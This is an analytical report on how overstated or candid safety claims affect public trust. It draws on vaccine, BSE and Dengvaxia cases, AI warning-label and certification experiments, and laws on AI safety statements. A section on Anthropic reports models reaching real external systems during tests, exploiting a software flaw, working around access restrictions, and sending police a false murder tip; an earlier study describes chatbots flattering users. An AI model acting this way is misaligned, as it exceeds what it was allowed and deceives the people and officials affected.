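Giving a range makes a claim less precise, but other disclosures make the product look worse. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, compared vague messages with open ones in experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Open messages that disclosed a vaccine's negative features made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated either, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

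Lower acceptance is a bad result for health authorities, who want people to take a good vaccine, but it may be the right result for AI. If a customer learns that an assistant gives wrong answers about inheritance tax and asks an accountant instead, the disclosure has worked. The developer also loses some business, though, and may not wait for any benefit from greater trust.

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a confident claim turns out to be wrong. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read that it was 60 per cent effective and had "a very good chance" of working for them. The other half read that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate,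 and that there was "a chance" it would work for them. Everyone then read that the best research put its effectiveness nearer 40 per cent.

Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. Afterwards, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but they fell further among people who had read the confident version (d = 0.34 for each measure). The groups then clearly differed in trust, but the difference in willingness was smaller (d = 0.20) and could have been due to chance.

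The cautious announcement was also wrong, because the true figure of 40 per cent lay outside its stated range, but it still protected the speaker somewhat. The range may not account for all of that protection, because the two announcements differed in other ways. For instance, the confident speaker said the vaccine "will significantly drive down the infection rate", while the cautious one said it "will hopefully" do so.

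Stedtnitz et al. ran a similar two-stage experiment with 2,165 people in December 2020. Adding a range to the statistics did not reduce people's belief in them or their intention to take the vaccine. When the results then turned out worse than expected but within the range, having seen the range partly protected people's confidence in the vaccine.

In both of these experiments, stating uncertainty did no harm at first, whereas Petersen and colleagues found that openness reduced acceptance. The results most likely differ because participants were given different kinds of information. A vaccine that is 50 to 70 per cent effective is about as attractive as one that is 60 per cent effective, but learning of a new drawback makes a vaccine less attractive. An AI developer can therefore probably state a margin of error with little harm, but should expect to lose some users if it publishes a list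 of failures.

It is also uncertain whether greater trust leads to greater acceptance. In Batteux's data, the two were correlated after the bad news. But *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* reports an experiment with about 1,700 people in which researchers raised or lowered trust in science (d = 0.49). People in the high-trust group were no more willing to keep their distance from others or wash their hands, and were slightly less willing to be vaccinated. A company that measures only trust may learn little about what its customers will do.

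### "Very unlikely"

Many organisations describe risk in words because numbers can look falsely precise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives each phrase an official probability range. For example, "very unlikely" means below 10 per cent and "very likely" means above 90 per cent.

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested these phrases on 25 samples of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, puts the total at almost 11,000 responses. People read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that the IPCC meant in each. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. They took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability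 than the IPCC did, and "very likely" to mean a lower one.

Readers' estimates of what probability words meant came closer to the official meanings when the numbers appeared beside the words. Publishing a table of the meanings elsewhere in the report is much less useful, because people rarely look at it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants in one of Budescu's surveys opened the link to the table only one time in eight.

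Wintle and colleagues tested how 924 people interpreted phrases from US intelligence reports. They measured agreement mainly by how far a reader's probability range for a phrase overlapped the official one. For example, if a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1 to 15 per cent and the official range is 5 to 20, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53 per cent. Average agreement was 32 per cent when people saw only the words and 66 per cent when the numbers followed in brackets. A link to a table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase, helped much less.

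The two official scales also differ from each other. An event with a 15 per cent chance is "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst but not to a climate scientist. Even specialists who use the same scale may interpret its terms differently. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 per cent or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche.

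These scales are too coarse for most claims about AI safety. The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1 per cent, which could still mean nearly a million failures a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Such phrases also leave out what the probability refers to. "The model is very unlikely to give dangerous advice" could be about one conversation, one user over a year, or the whole service over its lifetime, and it could be true of one conversation but almost certainly false of the whole service.

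Many people hear "approved" as a stronger promise than it is and phrases like "very unlikely" as weaker than they are. A developer that replaces "safe" with "very unlikely to cause harm" may make people more worried than the evidence warrants. If the developer adds a number, people will probably interpret the phrase more accurately.

### "No evidence of harm"

A company can truthfully say it has "no evidence of harm" after a thorough search that found nothing, or before anyone has looked. Readers can't tell which from the phrase alone. The most relevant recent experiment tested a nearly opposite phrase, "have not ruled out".

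In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page on vaccines and autism. The old version stated that there is no link, as a large body of research has found. The new version states that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" of one. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports a study in which Robert Böhm and colleagues showed 2,989 US adults the old text, the new text or neither. People who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to get recommended vaccinations and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar regardless of their politics.

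Here, uncertain wording lowered both acceptance and trust, whereas Petersen's negative disclosures lowered acceptance but raised trust. One difference is that Petersen's messages disclosed real drawbacks, while the CDC's new text suggested a doubt that the research does not support. It also included an accusation that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. That could easily account for some of the lost trust, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of "have not ruled out".

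Even so, the result is a warning to anyone who reports tests of an AI model. After 10,000 test conversations without a failure, a developer could write that it has found no evidence that the model gives dangerous advice. A critic could write that the tests have not ruled it out. Both statements are true and would remain true after ten million clean tests, so neither helps readers judge how strong the evidence is. *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reports that the researchers do not oppose openness about uncertainty but want communicators to state it in proportion to the evidence. The developer could do this by giving the number of tests and the highest failure rate that remains plausible, about 1 in 3,333.

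### The expectation gap

Accountants have studied for decades how people misunderstand audits. They use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what people think an audit guarantees and what it can deliver. Some investors expect an auditor to catch every fraud, or think a clean opinion means that the company is healthy. The auditor gives only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, and a company can report its finances accurately in the year before it collapses.

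A seal is even easier to misread than an auditor's report. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal that accountants gave to online shops for sound business and security practices. The seal raised shoppers' expectations of product quality, which the accountants had not checked. Similarly, a customer who sees "independently audited" on a bank's AI assistant may assume that the auditor checked the assistant's advice, when the auditor checked only whether the bank had followed its own testing policy.

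Better wording can correct only part of an expectation gap. Some of the public's expectations are reasonable, and auditors should do more to meet them.

### Warnings on AI

The short drug explanations changed what people chose, but a warning on a chatbot had much less effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In their experiment, 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side.

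One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's also warned that this can damage relationships and well-being. The basic banner had no detectable effect, although recent legislative proposals focus on such disclosures. The two fuller warnings slightly reduced trust in the chatbot (d between 0.11 and 0.18), and people who saw them rated it as less objective and were less inclined to use it again.

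But the warnings did not reliably change what people took from the conversation. People remained about as convinced that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment cannot rule out a small benefit. The researchers had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 were too small to matter, but the fuller warnings could have reduced how right people felt by up to about 0.2.

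The drug explanations may have worked better because they gave people a reason to prefer one of two products just before they had to choose. The chatbot warning was general, so each user had to work out whether it applied to her. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that others are easily flattered but doubt that they themselves are. They also suggest that much of the persuasion may come from the feeling of being understood, which the warnings did not reduce.

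A developer's disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", is weak evidence that users are protected, even if surveys show that it makes them more wary.

### Certificates for AI

Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71 per cent of investors with experience of robo-advisers (automated investment services) called certification very important when looking for a financial adviser. However, *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports that in experiments, AI labels have increased trust in some cases and made no difference in others. One proposed explanation is that a label helps most when a system seems moderately trustworthy, because people who already trust the system don't need the label and people who strongly distrust it ignore the label. This is plausible, but it can explain almost any result unless researchers measure trust before adding the label.

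Tausch and colleagues tested how people respond to a claim of mathematical proof as well as to a certificate. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to hand any part of it to an adviser. Some got an unlabelled robo-adviser. Others got one with a certificate from TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, or one whose correct functioning had been "formally proven". The rest got a certified human adviser.

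| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Felt understanding (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no label | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 |

The differences in trust and investment between the three AI advisers were small enough to be due to chance. The median investment was €65,000 with the verified adviser and €50,000 with each of the other two AI advisers, but a test suited to such uneven data found no reliable difference there either. People entrusted more money to the human adviser than to the AI advisers as a group.

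The labels in this experiment came with unusually frank qualifications. People who read about the certificate also read that it did not ensure that the adviser functioned correctly, and people who read about the proof also read that it did not cover standards or working processes. These qualifications may have reduced the reassurance. The experiment therefore does not rule out that "mathematically verified" on a bank's website, with no qualification, would reassure customers.

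Only felt understanding differed reliably, and it was higher for the verified adviser than for the unlabelled one. The researchers asked people whether they had an idea of how the adviser worked, what it was for and where its limits lay, but did not test whether these ideas were correct. The label also promised "formal guarantees for its correct functioning", although the verified property was only that the adviser took account of a client's risk preferences and goals. A customer could feel better informed while wrongly believing that the proof protected her from losses.

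At the end, half the participants read that their imaginary investment had gained 10 per cent a year over five years, and half read that it had lost 3 per cent a year. This result substantially affected how much they trusted the adviser and how dependable they thought it was. The certificate and the proof had made almost no difference to either.

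## How overstated safety claims lead to distrust

In the robo-adviser experiment, the investment result affected participants' trust even though nobody had promised them a profit. A company that has promised safety is in a worse position when its product fails, because the failure also gives people a reason to doubt what the company says.

Suppose the bank with the savings assistant advertises it as "proven safe", and a customer concludes that it cannot cost her money, which is more than the bank's tests support. Months later the assistant tells her, wrongly, that the state protects a deposit, and she loses £4,000. She must then decide whether she was unlucky or the bank misled her. If the bank had said that the assistant gives a seriously wrong answer about once in 3,000 conversations, she might blame bad luck, though she would still be angry. But she took "proven safe" to mean that such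 an error could not happen, so bad luck would not explain it. If she decides that the bank misled her, she may also start to doubt what it says about its mortgages, what other banks say about their assistants, and what auditors say about any of them.

Whether she thinks the bank was honest probably matters more than how much she lost. Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, summarise over 50 years of research as showing that people trust those who seem knowledgeable, similar to themselves, and honest. A wrong answer gives her reason to doubt the bank's knowledge. If the bank had promised safety, she also has reason to doubt its honesty, and therefore everything else it says.

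### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

The psychologist Paul Slovic gave the best-known evidence that failures affect trust more than successes do. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), he asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. The only good news with a substantial effect was that local people had been given the legal power to shut the plant. Slovic suggested several reasons. An accident happens on a particular day and makes the news, while a safe day passes unnoticed. People also find bad news more believable, and once they distrust someone they avoid the contact that might change their minds.

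It can be rational for trust to fall faster than it rises. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a company is careful about its safety claims. Suppose also that 2 per cent of careful companies' claims are false, compared with 20 per cent of careless companies'. If the company's next claim holds up, the reader should raise the estimate only from 80 to 83 per cent, because careless companies' claims usually hold up too. If the claim fails, the estimate should drop to 29 per cent. The company would then need 12 sound claims in a row to get back to 80.

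Later surveys found the same pattern but showed that it was less general. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had the larger effect, but people's existing views of the technology influenced how they took the news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys about the nuclear and food industries, in which the effect of a news item depended on both whether it was good or bad and how much people already trusted the industry. Existing trust or distrust can therefore survive some news that contradicts it. This is awkward for AI developers because most Americans already have little or no trust in AI companies' leaders.

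All these studies asked people to predict or report their own reactions. Good and bad news are also hard to match for size, because the nearest opposite of a serious accident is a year without one. Some of the measured asymmetry may come from that mismatch.

### When a protective product does the harm

People react more strongly when the thing that hurts them was supposed to protect them. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff tested this in five studies published in 2003. Participants felt worse about a crime, and wanted harsher punishment for it, if the offender had a duty to prevent that crime. They reacted similarly to safety products that caused the harm they were meant to prevent.

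Koehler and Gershoff asked people to choose between two air bags. With the first, a driver in a serious crash had a 2 per cent chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1 per cent, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the force of the air bag itself would kill the driver. Most people chose the first, though it nearly doubled their risk of death. When the extra 0.01 per cent did not involve the air bag causing the harm it was meant to prevent, most chose the safer one. Koehler and Gershoff called the preference for the first air bag "betrayal aversion".

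The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treated betrayal aversion as a moral rule of thumb that misfires. Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, disagreed. There is a good case for their view where people can hold someone responsible, because a protector who expects severe blame has more reason to take care. The argument is harder to extend to a driver choosing an air bag alone, because avoiding betrayal punishes nobody and makes her own death more likely.

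Economists have looked for the same aversion in games played for money. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) had people in six countries choose between a sure payment and a gamble. Either another player or chance decided the gamble's outcome, with the same payoffs and probabilities. People were less willing to gamble when another player decided. *What you don't know won't hurt you* argues that loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losses more than we like gains, could explain part of such differences. Its experiment kept the probability of betrayal fixed and varied whether players could find out that someone had betrayed them. Being able to find out had a substantial effect on its own, so betrayal aversion seems to be real.

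These experiments concern crimes, simple products and small sums of money, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation. If their results carry over, a chatbot sold to protect elderly people from fraud would probably cause more anger by helping a fraudster than a general chatbot would. A developer that makes safety part of its name or advertising may take on this risk for all its products.

### "It is safe to eat beef"

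In the mid-1980s British cattle began to die of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease. Ministers repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 a cat developed a similar disease, and scientists began to take the threat to humans much more seriously. That year the agriculture minister, John Gummer, fed a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in public, as the BBC later recounted. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease from BSE. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain.

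A public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips spent two and a half years and £27 million examining what had gone wrong with BSE, according to The Caterer's *Conservatives misjudged risks of BSE*. The BSE Inquiry (2000) concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent an alarmist overreaction. But the inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. It found that the public felt betrayed in 1996, and that confidence in government statements about risk suffered generally.

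The inquiry also found that the government failed to say that growing scientific knowledge about BSE had changed the likelihood of a danger to humans, though it did not conceal the knowledge itself. Officials answered each new worry by repeating that there was no evidence BSE could pass to humans and that beef was safe to eat. The statement about evidence could be literally true before 1996, but it did not establish that beef was safe.

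Beef was supposed to be safe because slaughterhouses removed the parts most likely to carry the infection. Lord Phillips told reporters, including The Independent, that the public was not always told this. The people responsible for removing those parts had not heard about the possible risk to humans. A worker who believes that beef is safe anyway has little reason to remove a spinal cord carefully, so the overstated claim probably weakened the safeguard it depended on.

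The inquiry could not test how the public would have reacted if ministers had been franker in the 1990s, so its view that reassurance damaged trust is a judgement. Many people would have been angry about the deaths whatever the government had said. But the case shows that people can feel betrayed by a claim even when the speaker believed it.

### The Dengvaxia warning

In April 2016 the Philippine health department began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, the first vaccine against dengue, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. In November 2017 its manufacturer, Sanofi, announced that the vaccine could increase the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the disease. A second dengue infection tends to be worse than a first, and the vaccine may act like a first infection. The government suspended the programme.

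By then more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose, according to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*. An estimated 80 to 85 per cent of children in the target group had already had dengue, and the vaccine partly protected them. The warning therefore applied to roughly 125,000 to 165,000 of the vaccinated children. Most parents had no way of knowing which group their child was in. Because the vaccine did not prevent every case even among children who had already had dengue, some vaccinated children would have fallen ill anyway. The public and the media widely blamed the vaccine for those cases too.

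Heidi Larson and colleagues surveyed 1,500 Filipinos about vaccines in 2015 and again in 2018. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82 to 21 per cent, and the share who strongly agreed that they are important fell from 93 to 32 per cent. The questions were about vaccines in general, and the evidence for the measles and polio vaccines had not changed.

The 21 per cent counts only people who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe, so the rest did not all think them unsafe. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* estimates that only 8.9 per cent of people in France strongly agreed in late 2015. The Philippine fall is still remarkably large. *Scared, powerless, insulted and embarrassed* reports that Filipino parents' trust in the government also declined, and that falling vaccination led to outbreaks of measles and polio.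 *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* reports that confidence had apparently rebounded by 2020.

Dengvaxia was one cause among several. Politicians exploited the scare, some reporting was wrong, and *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery* describes a health service that was already short of staff. But parents had reason to think this was more than bad luck, because some dengue specialists had warned about the risk before Sanofi did. Valido, Laksanawati and Utarini (2018), in *Acceptability of the dengue vaccination among parents in urban poor communities*, held discussions with 41 people in Quezon City in January 2018 and found that parents regretted the vaccination and trusted public institutions less. It was reasonable for them to doubt a health department that had run both programmes, but much less reasonable to doubt the measles vaccine,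 which had decades of evidence behind it.

### What Anthropic said and what it later reported

Anthropic presents itself as unusually serious about safety. In October 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" among its principles (*A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, 2025). Its formal claims are narrower than its reputation suggests. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, for example, covers only sabotage that contributes to a catastrophe, and excludes flattery, cheating on tests and deliberate misuse by people.

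On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models had got into other organisations' real systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. On 9 October, it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described less serious behaviour on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Models had used a software flaw, submitted a form they should not have, and worked around access restrictions. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the police responded that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families" (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)).

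The table compares some of the company's earlier statements with what it reported or did later.

| Earlier statement | Later report or action | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: summer 2025 models pose no significant risk of catastrophic sabotage. | October 2026: models took unintended actions on real websites, with minimal effects. | No. The claim was about contributing to catastrophes. |
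| July 2026: the security incidents were closer to operational failures, and the models appeared to think the targets were simulated. | September 2026: the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. | Yes. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims. |
| July 2026: a search of about 141,000 records found three incidents. | September 2026: there was a fourth, in records the search had missed. | The first count was too low. |
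| Before February 2026: Anthropic would pause on its own in some circumstances. | February 2026: it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. | It broke no factual claim, but it withdrew a promise. |

The September correction is the clearest case of overstatement. Anthropic had relied on the models' written statements about their own beliefs, and later tests cast doubt on those statements. The company also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misconduct this severe. That admission also bears on earlier reassurances, because readers had reasonably assumed that such checks would give a warning.

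Anthropic has a substantial defence. It corrected its July explanation within six weeks, even though the correction made it look worse. It widened its search to about 481 million records, found no other incidents as serious, and gave METR wide access to investigate independently. It had also described milder forms of the same behaviour when it released earlier models. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for internal evaluations after the October findings. It also notified every agency involved. Anthropic had not promised in its published risk reports that its models would never misbehave on a website.

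### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement, and that the signatories included safety researchers as well as people who want AI built as fast as possible.

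The statement criticises the company for conduct that does not match its "safety branding". It does not mention the incidents of July or October, so it is not simply a reaction to them. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) compares the company's branding and conduct in more detail. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that self-improving AI should be "pursued very carefully, if at all". The share sale documents disclosed that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its own code, and that the company might soon reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress.

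Anthropic can reply that these positions are consistent. It supports a coordinated slowdown that outsiders can verify, and a company can want everyone to slow down while believing that stopping alone would achieve little. But every company in a race can make that argument, and Anthropic once promised to pause without waiting for the others. Readers who relied on that promise have good reason to complain. The statement is less fair when it says the company weakened its pledges "quietly", since the change was national news in February.

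Like "proven safe", "not a safe AI company" gives no standard, so readers cannot tell whether it means that Anthropic's models are dangerous, that its plans are, or that it is no better than its rivals. On Gray Swan's cheating test, Claude models did better than most competitors. The signatories single out Anthropic because, in their view, it is the only company that sells itself as a safety company. Betrayal aversion would predict this, but it isn't proof, because critics also had a good tactical reason to act during a share sale.

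Some critics object to what Anthropic means by safety. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that the company has always concentrated on possible future catastrophes at the expense of present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. A well-supported claim about catastrophic sabotage offers little reassurance to someone who shares her view, and calling it a safety claim may seem misleading.

### Does candour make things worse?

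Anthropic's October report had a dull title and described the effects as minimal. Engadget's headline was *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026). The headline has some basis, but a reader who saw only it would probably imagine something much worse. Sanofi's warning was also candid, and confidence collapsed afterward. A company might conclude from these cases that it should say less.

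Disclosure can also penalise the more honest developer. If two developers each have ten incidents and only one publishes them, the public will think that developer is more dangerous. A reporting rule that applied to every developer would reduce this penalty.

But silence was not a good alternative in either case. Without Sanofi's warning, doctors would have gone on vaccinating children whom the vaccine might harm. Sanofi's warning reached parents after their children had received the vaccine, and Anthropic's report came after the events. In the experiments on vaccine announcements, by contrast, people who heard about uncertainty at the start lost less trust when the bad news came. These experiments support stating limits in the original claim more than they support expecting a late admission to restore trust.

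### Distrust that people have reason to feel

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, argues that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. People should trust the trustworthy but not the untrustworthy, and to tell them apart they need evidence about whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. A campaign that increased public trust in every AI developer would also increase trust in those whose claims are false.

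O'Neill also doubts that openness is enough, because publishing large amounts of information does not help people who cannot assess it. She considers deception a greater threat to trust than secrecy. A company could release thousands of pages of test results and still mislead its customers with an overstated safety claim on its home page.

Distrust can also be useful. *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (Aimone and Houser, 2011) found that, in laboratory games, groups containing people averse to betrayal achieved more reciprocity and more profitable exchange than groups without them. This may be because cautious people make others earn their cooperation. The benefit depends on people distrusting the right things, and the Philippine case shows the harm when caution spreads to vaccines that have earned trust.

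By O'Neill's standard, readers can judge Anthropic's claims separately instead of trusting or distrusting the company as a whole. They could give considerable weight to its reports of what its models did, because it has repeatedly published facts that damage it. They have less reason to rely on its first explanation of why a model did something, since it has had to withdraw one such explanation. They should be wary of any new promise to pause that the company could drop as it dropped the last one.

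## Legal limits on the words "safe" and "proven"

Customers usually can't check a company's safety claims themselves, so regulators in some industries restrict what sellers may say. A few American states have begun to do this for AI, though their laws cover only a small part of what developers say about safety.

### Pesticides, medicines and health products

ISO/IEC advise against using the adjective "safe", but US federal regulations prohibit it on pesticide labels. 40 CFR 156.10 lists "safe", "harmless" and "nontoxic to humans and pets" as examples of false or misleading statements, even if the label adds a qualification such as "when used as directed".

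Under the ban on qualified claims, a pesticide maker may not call its product safe even in the ordinary sense of the word, which YouGov's focus groups defined as harming nobody who follows the instructions. The likely reason is that pesticides are made to kill things and their labels carry warnings, which people have less reason to read if the front of the bottle says "safe". A related rule on hazardous household substances, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Deceptive use of disclaimers*, supports this explanation. Under that rule, a label with the required warnings still fails if it also describes a toxic substance as "Safe around pets".

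The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews pesticide labels before the products go on sale, so it can act before a label misleads anyone. The EPA's *Label Review Training* teaches reviewers to reject the slogan "The Safe & Natural Way to Sanitize & Clean". The EPA also treats "trusted" as a safety claim in its lists of problem wording.

European law on medicines restricts what an advertisement suggests, whatever words it uses. In advertising to the general public, Article 90 of the EU's Directive 2001/83/EC (in *Title VIIIa Information and Advertising*) forbids any suggestion that a medicine's effects "are guaranteed, are unaccompanied by adverse reactions" or are at least as good as another treatment's. Regulators have judged that an approved medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, but its maker still may not present that judgement as a promise to each patient. The reason given in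 the directive's preamble, which the ECJ quotes in *Gintec* (2007), is that excessive and ill-considered advertising could affect public health.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lets advertisers use strong words if they have the evidence, which for any health claim must be "competent and reliable scientific evidence," according to the law firm Cooley (2023). A company that advertises a supplement as "clinically proven" needs clinical results that prove the benefit. Even "clinically tested" can require such results. LexBlog describes an FTC example in which a "clinically tested ingredient" for blood flow implies that the tests found a benefit, though the words mean only that the ingredient was tested. Saying that an AI model was "red-teamed by outside experts" similarly invites readers to infer that the model did well.

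How much evidence is enough remains disputed. The FTC generally expects randomised trials to support claims of health benefits, but a federal court rejected the agency's demand for drug-level trials of a Bayer probiotic, according to HBW Insight's *FTC's Health Products Guidance*.

For AI, the FTC's approach has an advantage over banning a word, because it allows narrow claims that the evidence supports. However, it works best where experts agree on what counts as good evidence, and they often don't agree on that for the safety of general-purpose models.

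### The weapons scanner that missed a knife

In November 2024 the FTC applied its demand for evidence to Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners. The scanners stood at the entrances of thousands of American schools, hospitals and stadiums, and according to the BBC the company had claimed that they could detect all weapons. The FTC also objected to Evolv's claims about how well the scanners ignored harmless personal items. A buyer needs to know about both abilities, because a scanner that sounded an alarm for everyone would detect every weapon without showing who was carrying one.

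Citing the FTC's court filing, Gizmodo reports that a student carried a seven-inch knife through an Evolv scanner at a New York school in October 2022. The knife was later used in a stabbing, according to Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims*. The school then made the scanner more sensitive, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50 per cent.

Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC set out the order in its *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, which the court granted. The order bans unsupported claims about the scanners' ability to detect weapons and lets some schools cancel their contracts.

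*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes the claims at issue as "false and unsubstantiated". These are separate faults, because a company breaks the rule if it lacks evidence when it makes a claim, even if the claim later turns out to be true. The FTC could therefore act against an AI developer that advertised a model as "proven safe" without evidence, and it would not have to show that the model was dangerous.

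### New laws on what AI developers say

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Frontier models are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and must not mislead anyone about whether they follow it. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

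SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must happen in one of a few ways, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A developer that falsely advertised its chatbot as no help to scammers would probably not break this law. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but SB 53 sets no penalty for them.

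The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same ban and exemption. It rules out private lawsuits, and SB 53 likewise leaves its penalties to the attorney general. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's financial regulator gains broad power to write further rules, which might eventually include rules on wording. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

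The federal government could challenge these state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard".

For general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act mostly regulates what providers do and document. Providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can sign a code of practice and rely on it to show that they comply. But the Act reserves its declaration of conformity and CE mark for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider that follows the code can say so, but it can't put a CE mark on a general-purpose model, and no EU authority will have certified that the model is safe.

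| Law | Statements it covers | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Statements about catastrophic risk and the developer's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act | The same | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Information that a model provider gives the European Commission on request | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026 |
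| California's unfair competition law | Misleading business statements on any subject | $2,500 per violation | The state sued OpenAI in November 2026 |

A $1 million fine under SB 53 is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law can fine. Under the AI Act, a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, but the Act doesn't specifically cover the provider's public statements. General European consumer law does cover them, and even correct information can count as misleading under it if the overall presentation is likely to deceive.

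### The states' cases against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it of robust monitoring and secure test environments, and that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The caption cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and not limited to catastrophes.

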